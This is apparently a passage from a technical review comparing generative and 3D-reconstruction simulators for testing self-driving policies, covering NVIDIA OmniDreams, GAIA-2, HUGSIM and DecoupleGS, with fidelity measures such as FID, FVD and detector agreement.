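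The generated clip will differ from any recording in harmless details, such as the colour of a parked car, so comparing them pixel by pixel would penalize the wrong things. NVIDIA instead uses two other networks to judge the clip. One of them, the teacher, stands for real video and stays fixed. The other keeps learning what the generator's own output looks like. Both receive the generated clip x̂ with noise added, written x̂_t, and estimate the clean version. The difference between their estimates gives the generator something to aim for:

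target = x̂ + f_real(x̂_t, t) − f_gen(x̂_t, t).

If the two networks' predictions match, the target is the clip itself and the generator doesn't need to change. If they differ, training moves the generator towards what the teacher predicts for real video. The teacher is also a video model, so OmniDreams can learn its mistakes.

This training also teaches the generator to finish a block in two denoising steps. On one GB300, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, the single-camera version generates 8 frames in 118 milliseconds. That is 68 frames a second, faster than the 30 needed for real time. With four cameras, the same chip generates only 12 frames a second for each camera, and NVIDIA needed 16 chips to raise that to 105.

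### Whether detectors find the cars and lanes

NVIDIA tested each stage of the single-camera model on 1,000 clips kept out of training. It ran existing vehicle and lane detectors on the generated frames to see whether they found what the map specified. It also calculated the Fréchet video distance (FVD), the video counterpart of FID, where lower is again better.

| Version of OmniDreams | FVD | Vehicle detection (0 to 1) | Lane detection (0 to 1) |
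|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bidirectional | 26.8 | 0.378 | 0.823 |
| Causal, after Diffusion Forcing | 31.7 | 0.221 | 0.775 |
| Causal, after Self Forcing | 24.8 | 0.400 | 0.828 |
| The same, with the fast decoder | 45.4 | 0.376 | 0.813 |

Making the model causal lowered its vehicle detection score by about 40%, and Self Forcing more than made up the loss. The last row matters most for closed-loop tests, because the speed of 68 frames a second depends on a lightweight decoder, the part that turns compressed frames into pixels. This decoder nearly doubled FVD but lowered the detection score by only 6%. Diffusion Forcing changed FVD little but detection a lot, so a tester who looked only at FVD would misjudge which version hurts detection more.

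*NVIDIA OmniDreams* doesn't give the detectors' scores on the real clips, a baseline that DriveArena's fidelity test did include, so it is hard to say how good 0.400 is. NVIDIA partly attributes the distilled model's lead over the bidirectional one to the 58,000 high-quality videos it chose for the last stage. The distilled model may also score higher because it draws unusually typical cars, which are easier to detect than real ones. If so, the higher score would be a reason for concern, since easily recognized cars also make a street easier to drive in.

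The vehicle score allows for some error in distance. The distilled model scores 0.255 on a stricter version that penalizes these errors. Camera-based detectors also misjudge distance in real images, so the generator may not be responsible for the difference. The cause is still worth checking, because a driving policy may brake too late if it overestimates the distance to a car. There are no equivalent scores for pedestrians or cyclists, only example videos.

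NVIDIA also turned an earlier version of the network into a driving policy. In a simulator reconstructed from real drives, the policy collided in 4.2% of runs, against 6.9% for the much larger Alpamayo 1.5. *World Models*, a 2026 survey, treats it as an open question whether realistic video generation improves planning or only supplies extra training data. NVIDIA's result suggests that learning to predict video teaches a network something useful for driving. But testing such a policy inside OmniDreams is risky because the two may share blind spots. If the original network never learned what a low, empty trailer looks like, the simulator may draw it badly and the policy may overlook a real one.

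### How small errors grow

Self Forcing makes the model more tolerant of its own mistakes, but they still accumulate, causing a gradual change called drift. If a wall comes out slightly too smooth, the next frames take their texture partly from that wall and may smooth it further. Within a second or so, the frames showing the original texture have left the cache, so the model can no longer refer to them.

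The rendered map should limit drift in the things it covers. AlpaSim redraws the lanes and boxes at every step from exact positions, so if the video model misplaces a lane in one frame, it has a correct outline to follow in the next. The map provides no such outline for buildings, road surfaces or lighting.

NVIDIA measured drift by generating 20-second videos and calculating FVD separately for each five-second stretch. It compared two versions of the model. The first learned from a teacher trained on short clips, and its images began to shift once a run lasted longer than those clips. For the second, NVIDIA trained a new teacher on longer clips and continued Self Forcing with it.

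| FVD by part of the video | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short-context teacher only | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| Then long-context teacher | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

FVD depends on the length and number of clips, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 24.8 in the earlier table. Even with the long-context teacher, which helps a lot, FVD almost triples within 20 seconds. NVIDIA describes runs of several minutes as stable "without obvious visual collapse", which is compatible with this result because a video can look acceptable while its statistics move steadily away from those of real footage. A full DriveArena route lasts six times as long as the videos in this test.

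A rising FVD doesn't show whether the policy drives differently. To find out, a tester could generate the first 15 seconds of a recorded drive, keeping the ego vehicle on its recorded path. At 5, 10 and 15 seconds, the tester would compare the policy's plan from the generated frames with its plan from the real frames at the same moment. This would show how long a run can last before drift affects the driving.

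### Half a second without feedback

Generating frames in blocks delays the policy's response. The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, which cover 533 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. AlpaSim has to supply the positions of the ego vehicle and all other road users for all 16 frames before OmniDreams can start, and if any of them changed course partway through, the video would be wrong. In NVIDIA's closed-loop comparison, the policies therefore made a new plan only every 533 milliseconds, whereas the usual test of Alpamayo 1.5 allows one every 100 milliseconds.

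At 50 km/h, a car travels 7.4 metres during one block. If a child runs into the road just after a block begins, the policy can't brake until the next one, so a good policy might hit a child it would have avoided on the road. Other drivers can't respond to the ego vehicle during the block either. DriveArena's half-second cycle has almost the same limitation.

A faster chip would generate each block sooner but wouldn't remove this delay, because the block would still cover 533 milliseconds of simulated driving. Blocks of 8 frames would halve the delay, and NVIDIA hopes eventually to generate one frame at a time. It also considered letting the policy keep planning during a block without new images. Production driving software can often cope with images that lag behind the car's position, but research policies mostly can't. A tester could measure how much the delay matters by running the same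 policy at both planning rates, in a simulator that allows both, and counting how many outcomes change.

### Making rare events

The main reason to accept drift and delay is that a generative model can produce situations that cars seldom record. A crash happens about once every 535,000 miles in the US, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, and any particular kind of crash is much rarer. OmniDreams lets a tester vary a scene by editing the model's inputs. Changing the text can turn day into night or add snow, and changing the map can move another car into the ego vehicle's lane. Editing the first frame can, for instance, put a cow in the road.

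If the cow is added to the first frame but not to the map, the generated video often has visual artefacts and inconsistent movement. In the training data, the map has boxes for the moving objects visible to the camera, so the network learns to rely on the boxes for their position and motion. Here the map shows an empty road, so the model has no information about where the cow should go.

NVIDIA addressed this by training a variant with some of the moving objects' boxes removed at random, so the network had to predict the motion of objects without boxes from earlier frames and the surrounding scene. In the published examples, inserted objects move plausibly through the rest of the video.

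That improves the images but not the scoring, because AlpaSim would still have no box for the cow. A policy could drive through the cow without registering a collision, while one that swerved off the road would be penalized. The tester could add a box by hand, but the generator determines how the cow moves, so the box might not match the video.

Gen-NCAP, a simulator that Li, Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, creates scenarios by adding generated objects to existing scenes. Its name refers to the European New Car Assessment Programme, which crash-tests new cars. One model creates a 3D object from a text prompt, and another, trained on images and language, finds a suitable place for it in the scene. A video world model then repairs the frames, because the inserted object often doesn't quite fit its background and the scene can look blurry from new viewpoints. The researchers used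 this process to make 300 interactive scenarios covering eight types of rare situation.

Because the object has a known shape and position, the simulator can check for collisions with it. The repair step could weaken this advantage if it moved the object's outline in the image. Comparing the outline before and after the repair would show whether it moved.

Evidence of realism is weakest for the rarest scenes. NVIDIA's held-out clips include snow, construction zones, strollers and accident scenes, so its scores give some evidence of realism in moderately unusual driving. For rarer scenes, such as encounters with cows, nobody has enough real clips to calculate an FVD.

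### When the world adapts to the driver

Dangerous driving by the ego vehicle is another source of rare events. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Wayve's successor to GAIA-1, lets a user set the ego vehicle's speed and the curve of its path, place other road users with 3D boxes, and specify the weather, road type and traffic-light state. It can also insert a vehicle into a masked part of a real video and leave the rest unchanged. The model has 8.4 billion parameters and generates video for up to five cameras. Wayve trained it on about 25 million two-second clips from the UK, the US and Germany.

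In one demonstration, Russell and colleagues started from real frames and steered the ego vehicle into oncoming traffic. In the generated video, it slowed down and the oncoming vehicle swerved to avoid it, though they had requested neither. Recordings contain few such near-collisions, so there is little reason to assume that real drivers would swerve as readily. If they don't, a policy that causes such emergencies will look safer in simulation than it is.

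A video model can also hide a policy's mistakes by generating surroundings that fit them. Russell and colleagues gave GAIA-2 no images, only the speed of a car setting off from a standstill, and it generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. They present this as a sign that the model produces plausible surroundings for an action. But in a test, the policy chooses the action. Drivers in the training data usually set off because the light has changed, and a model can learn that the two go together without learning which causes which. If a policy set off at a red light, the model might then turn the light green, and the test would not reveal a serious fault.

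Fixing the state of the traffic lights in advance should prevent this, and GAIA-2 has a control for doing so. OmniDreams avoids part of the problem because AlpaSim decides where the other road users go. A simple check would be to start the car at a red light in many scenes, vary only its speed, and count how often the light changes colour.

Russell and colleagues measured how well the road users generated by GAIA-2 filled their bounding boxes, and the fit improved during training. They didn't test a driving policy in the model. They acknowledge that long or complex scenes are occasionally inconsistent and that the model needs a lot of computing power. GAIA-2 takes 50 denoising steps, compared with two in OmniDreams.

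### What Wayve and Waymo have published about accuracy

Wayve designed its next model, GAIA-3, for testing. James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that the model has 15 billion parameters and was trained on ten times as much data as GAIA-2. It can generate safety-critical variations of a scene and show the same scene through the cameras of a different vehicle. According to Wayve, early studies found that results from simulated tests closely match those from real driving, and that testers reject a fifth as many synthetic tests as before.

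The first claim is what a developer needs to know, but the announcement gives no figures for it. It leaves out how many situations Wayve compared, which outcomes matched and whether the model missed any real failures. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project to validate generative world models for safety evaluation.

Waymo introduced its own model, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Further training enabled it to produce both camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements from the car's laser scanners. Engineers can control the ego vehicle's driving, the scene's layout (including traffic lights and other road users), and the weather or time of day. Examples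 include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. A more efficient version handles longer scenes.

Waymo's announcement consists of descriptions and selected videos. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that it contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, and Waymo doesn't appear to have published any since. Outsiders therefore have nothing comparable to NVIDIA's detector scores or drift measurements. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

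Newer general models still need such measurements. Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026 and acknowledges that objects and visual details can still drift over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026).

Waymo can compare generated lidar data with real measurements for ordinary streets, but it says the model also produces scenes that its fleet has never observed. To generate lidar data for an elephant, for example, the model has to combine what it learned about elephants from ordinary video with what it learned about lidar from traffic. The model can also convert a dashcam video into a full simulation, which Waymo says offers "the highest degree of realism and factuality". That may be true of what the dashcam recorded, but the model has to invent the views to the side and rear and all the lidar data. Waymo could test both abilities by recording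 unusual objects on a closed track with a dashcam and a car's full set of sensors, then comparing the generated lidar data with the measured data.

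## Rebuilding recorded drives in 3D, and choosing between the two approaches

A reconstruction-based simulator builds a 3D scene from a test car's recording of a real street. Kerbs and parked cars stay where they were during the recording, however often the driving policy passes them, which a video model can't guarantee. But the simulator has sensor data only from the path the test car drove.

### From a recording to a 3D model

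*UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole process for a simulator from the self-driving company Waabi. The simulator needs only one recording. Each test recording covered eight seconds of driving in San Francisco, with 80 front-camera images and the matching lidar scans.

The software first needs the camera's position and direction for every image. It locates a surface by how the surface shifts from one image to the next, so an error in the camera's position misplaces surfaces in the reconstructed street. According to *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), images with known camera positions are enough to fit a model, but lidar can significantly improve its geometry, so driving systems commonly use both.

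Next, the software separates the street from everything that moved. Otherwise, a cyclist who appears in forty places in forty images would leave a smear along the road. UniSim puts a 3D box around each road user, follows the box through the recording and builds a separate model inside it. The program can then move a car in the simulation by moving its box. Other methods learn the split from the recording, without labelled boxes.

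Then the software fits the model to all the recorded images. It renders an image from the position of a real camera, compares it with the photograph taken there, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It repeats this thousands of times.

At each moment of a test, the simulator puts each road user's box in its current position and renders the scene from the ego vehicle's new position.

### How a pixel gets its colour

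There are two common ways to store the scene. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. 3D Gaussian splatting uses millions of soft-edged ellipsoids instead. Each one has a centre μ, a shape and orientation Σ, an opacity α and a colour that can change with the viewing direction. Its opacity at a point x fades with distance from the centre:

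G(x) = α · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

To colour a pixel, both methods add up what lies along the line of sight through that pixel, from near to far:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ · αᵢ · Π_{j<i} (1 − αⱼ).

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th sample or ellipsoid on the line, and αᵢ is its opacity there, between 0 and 1. The product is the share of light that gets past everything in front of that sample or ellipsoid. Suppose the line passes through the edge of a hedge with opacity 0.5, then a parked car with opacity 0.9, then a wall with opacity 1. The hedge supplies 50% of the pixel's colour, the car 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, and the wall the remaining 5%.

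The rendered pixel changes smoothly with every colour, opacity and position, so the software can calculate which way to adjust each of them during fitting. But many arrangements can produce the same pixel. A grey wall ten metres away and a grey haze five metres away can match a photograph equally well, and the software needs a lidar measurement or a view from another position to tell them apart.

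The main practical difference between the two methods is speed. A NeRF has to run its network at many points along every line of sight, whereas a graphics chip can project the ellipsoids straight onto the image. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. The NeRF-based NeuRAD rendered 2.6 frames a second, and the paper's own Gaussian simulator rendered 89.

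### From UniSim to DecoupleGS

A passing car records only one side of most vehicles, so UniSim fills in the hidden parts by learning what all the vehicles in its training data have in common. It also assumes that the left and right sides of a vehicle match.

NeuRAD followed in 2024 and modeled the sensors more closely, including how a camera reads out its image row by row while the car is moving, how a lidar beam widens with distance and why some pulses never return. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) used NeuRAD to reconstruct nuScenes drives, but only the 491 of 750 training drives recorded by day and without rain. A tester can't use scenes chosen this way to check how a policy copes with rain or darkness, and so should ask which recordings the developer left out.

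HUGSIM is a closed-loop simulator built on Gaussian splatting that needs camera images but no lidar. It has more than 70 scenes from four public datasets and over 400 scenarios, some with cars that try to hit the ego vehicle. To add traffic, Zhou and colleagues reconstructed more than 100 cars from photographs taken from all sides, because cars reconstructed from the original drives looked poor from new angles. They placed a soft shadow under each added car, as if the sun were directly overhead.

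HUGSIM also uses the ellipsoids to detect when the car hits its surroundings. It counts how many lie inside the ego vehicle's box, ignoring those that are nearly transparent or belong to the road surface, and reports a collision if there are too many. Stray ellipsoids floating in the air could therefore trigger a false collision. Zhou and colleagues changed how the model learns its object labels partly to remove these strays.

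NVIDIA's reconstruction system, NuRec, also uses 3D Gaussians. It is the default renderer in AlpaSim, the open-source simulator that runs OmniDreams. AlpaSim runs the renderer, policy, traffic and physics as separate services, so a tester can replace NuRec with OmniDreams and leave the rest unchanged.

*DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, August 2026) focuses on putting many movable cars into a reconstructed street. The program removes the original traffic and adds vehicles from a separate library. It colours each vehicle to match the light around it and aligns the vehicle's path with the lanes on a map. Without the alignment step, the cars' average distance from the lane centre rose from 0.05 to 0.48 metres. The added cars respond to the ego vehicle by braking or changing lanes.

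DecoupleGS takes roughly 45 minutes to prepare a street from about 200 images on one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, and 15 minutes to prepare each new vehicle. The simulator then runs at about 45 frames a second, and the plans UniAD makes from simulated images stay fairly close to those it makes from real ones. DecoupleGS simulates only cameras, handles mainly rigid road users, and may struggle with overpasses and complex shadows.

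### Why the images get worse away from the recorded path

The most obvious cause is that some surfaces are missing from the recording. If the test car drove past a parked lorry, its cameras may never have recorded the pavement behind it. A policy that pulls out further or stops earlier can bring that pavement into view, and the simulator must then either fill the area with a guess or leave a hole.

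The reconstruction can also misplace surfaces that the cameras did see. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and an unbroken lane line runs 2 metres to its left. The software might place the line 30 centimetres above the road and 1.6 metres to the left. From anywhere on a straight recorded path, this floating line covers the same pixels as the real one, so fitting the reconstruction to the recorded images doesn't correct the error. But if the policy steers the car 2 metres to the right, the line appears half a metre too far to the left, and the policy may then steer towards the wrong position.

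Cameras mounted further apart would reduce this ambiguity. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the road by checking the depth of the rendered images, but badly placed ellipsoids could still produce a depth map that looked right. Forcing neighbouring patches of road to be nearly flat worked better.

Their test of this rule shows that comparing simulators only on the recorded drive can lead a tester to pick the one with more distorted lanes. On the recorded path, images rendered without the rule matched the real ones slightly better, with a pixel-by-pixel score of 28.0 against 27.4 (higher is better). Away from the path, the rule reduced a statistical distance from real images from 0.249 to 0.196 (lower is better).

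The box around a moving object can move and turn, but its contents keep their shape. This works for cars but not for pedestrians, whose legs swing as they walk. The software averages the leg positions into a blur or slides a stiff figure across the road. A policy that uses a person's stride to predict whether they are about to cross loses that cue in the simulator. UniSim, HUGSIM and DecoupleGS leave moving limbs to future work.

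Yang, Chen and colleagues tested how a modest change of path affects an object detector trained on real images. It scored 40.9 on real images, 40.2 on images reconstructed along the recorded path, and 37.0 when they shifted the path 2 metres sideways. The loss on the recorded path is tiny, and even the shifted images remain usable for this detector. A separate measure of image quality, where lower is better, worsened from 74.7 at 2 metres to 97.5 at 3 metres.

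In closed loop, these errors can compound, because a policy that drifts slightly gets slightly worse images, which may make it drift further. If it then crashes, it may be hard to tell how much the policy caused the crash and how much the images did. HUGSIM also renders views very close to objects poorly, which is a serious limitation for a safety test because the last moments before a collision consist of such views.

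Researchers usually respond by limiting how far the car may stray from the recorded path. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a HUGSIM run ends if the car goes too far from it. The paper also found that three policies had almost the same open-loop errors on HUGSIM's images as on real ones, and took this to confirm that the simulator is faithful. This is weak evidence, given how well VAD could plan with blank images. UniSim's detector scores are more convincing because a detector has to use the image.

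### NVIDIA's test of the two approaches

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* compared generation and reconstruction at increasing distances from the recorded path. Driving policies first drove in AlpaSim, some with images from NuRec and some with images from OmniDreams. The paper then replayed every resulting path in both simulators, so that both showed the view from the same positions. It grouped the four-camera videos by their average distance from the recorded path and calculated each group's FVD against real recordings.

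Near the path, the two simulators had similar scores. Further away, NuRec's FVD rose sharply, while OmniDreams's stayed much more stable. This is expected, since a reconstruction runs out of recorded data, while a generative model can draw on its training data.

But a video can have a low FVD without matching the street that was recorded. If OmniDreams replaces an unseen bus shelter with a plausible hedge, its FVD may hardly change. NuRec may show the real shelter with a faint double edge and get a worse score. The measure also favours OmniDreams because Self Forcing trains the model to make its clips statistically similar to real video.

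NVIDIA makes both NuRec and OmniDreams, so it had little competitive reason to handicap NuRec. But it was presenting OmniDreams as the next step beyond reconstruction, so an independent repeat of the test would be more convincing. A stronger test would use two real drives along the same street in neighbouring lanes. The tester would reconstruct the street from the first drive and render it from the second car's path. OmniDreams could start from the first car's image and follow the same path. Comparing both results with the second car's camera footage would show which simulator put the kerbs, signs and parked cars in the right places.

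NVIDIA's closed-loop comparison of policies counts a collision or a departure from the road only if the ego vehicle is within 4 metres of the recorded path, a little more than the width of a lane. NVIDIA argues that NuRec stays so close to the original recording in this zone that its results are a strong reference for how a policy would behave in reality. The ranking of four policies was the same in both simulators. But the limit can hide real failures, because if a policy takes a wrong turn and crashes 10 metres from the path, the crash doesn't count. Reporting such runs separately, as tests with no valid result, would be safer than counting them as runs without an incident.

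A suitable limit also depends on the scene. A four-metre limit may be too high on a narrow street full of parked cars, where a small sideways movement reveals many unseen surfaces, and too low on an empty motorway.

### Repairing reconstructed images

A generative model can also clean up the images from a reconstruction. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams on pairs of images, each a flawed rendering and a clean picture of the same view. The model starts from the flawed rendering instead of random noise, so the layout of the street is already in place. It also uses its earlier frames, which should stop the repairs from flickering.

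In NVIDIA's published examples, the repair removes blur, ghosting and holes without changing the road layout. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* gives no measurements of how often the repair changes parts of the scene that were already correct.

That is the most important number for a safety test. A grey smear beside a parked van could be a rendering fault or a badly reconstructed child. The repair network works from the image and its memory of earlier frames, and its training favours whatever is most common in clean images, usually an empty road. If it removes the child while AlpaSim still has a box there, the policy will hit someone it couldn't see, and the test will produce a false alarm. If it draws a pedestrian where there is no box, the policy may brake unnecessarily.

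An error in the repair is harder to notice when it makes the scene clearer than it was on the real drive. Suppose glare partly hid a cyclist, and the network redraws the cyclist with a crisp outline. The policy will probably brake in time, but the cyclist is no longer hard to see, which was the difficulty the test was supposed to include.

A tester could measure these effects by placing known objects, such as cones, a fallen ladder or a child on a scooter, slightly off the recorded path. Running a detector before and after the repair would show how many objects disappeared and how many were added. The test should include objects that are rare in driving footage, since the network is most likely to get those wrong.

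Generation matters even more when the recording is too poor for a reconstruction. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary dashcam videos, which often capture rare events but show only the view ahead. Gaussian splatting needs overlapping views and accurate camera positions, and a dashcam clip may have neither. The system estimates the car's movement and the depth of each pixel, then shifts pixels from the front view into the side views. For the rear cameras, it uses earlier front images, because the car has since driven past what they show. A video model then generates whatever is still missing.

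Liu and colleagues built the system to produce training data, but its mask of the areas in each view that come from real pixels would also be useful for testing. A simulator with such a mask could warn the tester when a crash depended on something the model had generated, such as a car approaching from a side street that the dashcam never showed.

### Which simulator for which test

The figures for computing requirements come from DecoupleGS and OmniDreams, which run on very different hardware, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

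| | Reconstruction-based | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to a known event | High near the recorded path | Limited to what the first image, map and text specify |
| Freedom to change the scene | Can move or add cars, but weather and most lighting are fixed | Can change weather, time of day and objects |
| 3D consistency | Built in for the static scene | Learned, and may drift |
| Computing cost | About 45 minutes per scene, then one gaming card | Expensive training, then four data-centre chips to run four cameras in real time |
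| Data needed | A calibrated recording of each street | Thousands of hours for training, then one image per camera and a map with object boxes for each scene |

If a test car had a near miss at a junction and the developer wants to know whether the new software would have braked earlier, a reconstruction is the better choice. The answer depends on the details of that junction, such as a hedge that blocked the view. A reconstruction also renders the same image every time from the same position, so random noise in the images can't explain a difference in behavior between two software versions. Small variations are reasonable too, such as having the other car arrive a second later, as long as the ego vehicle stays near its recorded path.

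A generative simulator is more useful for finding out whether a policy has trouble with snow, animals or unusual loads, for which the developer may have no recordings. If the policy fails in simulation, the tester can investigate by looking for the same weakness in real images or staging a similar situation on a closed track. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may have generated an unusually easy version of the hazard.

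Neither approach works well for large departures from the recording, such as an emergency swerve across two lanes. A reconstruction will probably look distorted, and a generative model will produce a clean image that may not match the real street. A hand-built simulator avoids both problems but is less realistic. If the manoeuvre is important enough, the developer can also send a test car to record the street from both lanes before reconstructing it.

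When a developer needs thousands of scenes, the choice may depend on how much computing and recording each approach requires. At 45 minutes each, a thousand reconstructions would take one graphics card about a month, though the work is easy to divide among several cards. Collecting a good recording of every street is harder. OmniDreams avoids that work, but NVIDIA acknowledges that it needs much more computing power for each test run than a finished reconstruction does. A developer who reruns the same thousand scenes for every software release would save a lot of computing by reconstructing them once, but a generative model might be better for scenes that are needed only a few times.

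## Measuring the gap in what the policy sees

The driving policy should respond to simulated images as it would to real ones, however the simulator makes them. To check this, a tester compares real and simulated versions of the same streets, with the traffic and the car's position unchanged. Comparing image statistics is easiest but gives the weakest evidence about driving. Running a detector on both versions gives better evidence, and running the planner is better still. A tester can also train a network on simulated images and test it on real ones.

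### Comparing image statistics

The standard scores are FID for single images and FVD for video. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, from November 2026, still uses both, along with a newer video score called JEDi.

To calculate FID, a program passes each image through Inception v3, a network trained to recognize what a photograph shows. *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2023) describes the procedure. The program keeps 2,048 numbers per image, called features, from a late layer of the network. It then calculates the average μ of these features over all the images, and their covariance Σ, which records how much they vary and which ones vary together. With r for the real set and s for the simulated set,

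FID = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^½).

The first term compares the averages and the second compares the spreads (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). FVD applies the same formula to features from a network that processes short clips, so it also responds to flicker and strange motion.

A small example shows what the formula can miss. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently. One is 1 if the image contains a pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't, and the other is brightness. Ten of 1,000 real images contain a pedestrian, so the pedestrian feature has an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.0995.

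Simulator A gets the brightness right but never draws a pedestrian. Its pedestrian feature is always 0, so its distance from the real set is 0.01² + 0.0995² = 0.01. Simulator B draws every pedestrian but makes all the images brighter by 0.1, so its distance is 0.1² = 0.01. The two scores are identical, though only simulator A would hide a policy's failure to brake for people. A simulator that drew ten pedestrians in the wrong ten images could get a perfect score of 0, because the formula doesn't compare each image with its real counterpart.

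Real features are less clear-cut, which probably makes the problem worse. Inception averages its late features over the whole image, so a distant pedestrian has little effect on them.

Published scores for driving generators have improved a lot. According to the survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025), early generators had an FID of about 15 and an FVD of 180–340 on nuScenes, while the best recent ones reached an FID of 4–5 and an FVD of about 60. The survey still found a significant gap between generated and real scenes in detection and planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* also warns that a world model can score well while missing rare interactions and unusual road users.

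These scores don't need matching pairs of images, which is their main advantage. Away from the recorded path there is usually no real photograph to compare with, so FID may be the only one of these measures available.

### Running a detector on both versions

A more direct check is to give a detector trained on real images both a real image and a simulated copy of it. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* did this with three detectors on 111 nuScenes drives reconstructed with NeuRAD. The researchers kept the test images out of the reconstruction, so NeuRAD had to render views between the ones it was fitted to.

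Besides the usual detection score (mAP), they calculated a detection agreement. They treated the detections from the real images as the truth and scored the detections from the rendered images against them, allowing position errors of up to 2 metres. Then they swapped the two sets and averaged the scores. A van that the detector misses in both versions doesn't lower the agreement, which is right because a good simulator should reproduce the detector's mistakes too.

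| Detector | mAP, real images | mAP, rendered images | Detection agreement (0 to 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |

PETR and BEVFormer perform equally well on real images, but on rendered ones PETR loses about half its score and BEVFormer loses a quarter. The gap therefore depends on both the simulator and the software being tested, so a simulator that one company has validated for its own policy may be unsuitable for another's. Most of the loss came from missed objects and false detections. When the detectors did find an object, they estimated its size and direction nearly as well as on real images.

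The researchers shrank the gap by training the detector further on data that included rendered images. This raised FCOS3D's score on rendered images from 13.5 to 23.5 and lowered its score on real images by only one point. This is sensible if the developer then puts the retrained detector in the car. Otherwise, the developer is testing different software from what the car runs on the road.

Detectors also reveal problems in generated video. Liang and colleagues found that even visually appealing generated worlds can reduce detection or segmentation accuracy by 30–50%. UniAD's detection score fell by more than half on DriveArena's images.

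### Why matching averages are not enough

Suppose a detector finds 80 out of 100 pedestrians in real images, and also 80 out of 100 in the simulated copies. The matching averages don't show whether it missed the same pedestrians. If it missed the same 20 both times, the simulator has reproduced the detector's weakness. If it missed a different 20 in simulation, the two sets of results disagree about 40 pedestrians. The detector finds 20 of them only in simulation, which creates false confidence, and the other 20 only in reality, which creates false alarms about failures that don't occur with the real images.

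A tester should therefore match the results frame by frame and report the two kinds of disagreement separately. The timing of the disagreements also matters. Missing a pedestrian in every tenth frame may hardly affect the driving, but missing the same pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, at two frames a second, leaves the policy with no detection of that person for five seconds.

Rare objects need their own detection scores. The nuScenes detection score averages ten classes, so a fall from 40 to 0 in one class lowers it by only 4 points. The loss would be even harder to see in a count of all objects, because cars greatly outnumber the rarer road users. NVIDIA's detector scores for OmniDreams cover vehicles and lanes but not pedestrians.

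Liang and colleagues include a test that can evaluate one object class at a time. It crops each object from the generated frame, using the box where the object should be, and passes the crop to a classifier trained on real examples of that class. This can show that a generator draws cars well but pedestrians poorly. A tester would still have to collect enough examples of each class, which may be the hardest part for a class such as wheelchair users on the road.

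### Do image scores predict what a detector sees?

The evidence is mixed on whether FID reliably predicts detector errors, which would let testers skip much of this work. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, compared 13 image metrics with the behaviour of two networks. One was a vehicle detector, which they ran on real street scenes and computer-drawn copies of them. The other steered a 1:16 scale car around an indoor track. They made the drawn images more realistic with six versions of two image-translation models, then checked whether better metric scores went with smaller errors.

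FID's correlation was 0.24 with the detector's errors and 0.64 with the steering errors. Neither was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few translation models. The metrics that compare individual pairs of images were even less consistent. For one family of models, greater pixel-by-pixel similarity went with smaller steering errors, but for the other, the images most similar to the real ones tended to produce larger detection errors.

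The metric that worked best compared only the pixels that mattered to the task. Lambertenghi and Stocco trained a segmentation network to label every pixel, then compared vehicle pixels for the detector and road pixels for the steering network. The metric correlated with detection errors at 0.15–0.57 and with steering errors at 0.31–0.44, always in the expected direction. Most of the correlation disappeared when they included all the relevant classes, probably because sky and trees diluted the result. Even a correlation of 0.57 is too weak for the metric to replace running the detector.

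*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* reports results more favourable to FID. Across reconstructed drives, BEVFormer's detection agreement was most closely related to FID and LPIPS, a metric that compares two images using a neural network's features. When the researchers moved the car 2 metres sideways, FID rose from 52 to 96 and a retrained BEVFormer's agreement fell from 77 to 60.

The NeRF study compared drives rendered by the same method, so the images had similar kinds of flaws and differed mainly in how severe those flaws were. Lambertenghi and Stocco compared different models, whose flaws could differ in kind. FID therefore seems useful for finding the worst scenes in one simulator, but much less useful for choosing between simulators.

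### Lidar needs its own test

Many policies also use lidar, and a simulator can produce good images but poor lidar data. A lidar return depends on the material the beam hits and the angle of impact. *LiDARsim* (2020) suggests that simulators with hand-built worlds have a large gap partly because their simplified physics leaves these effects out. The paper bases its own simulator on real recordings and reports a "very small domain gap".

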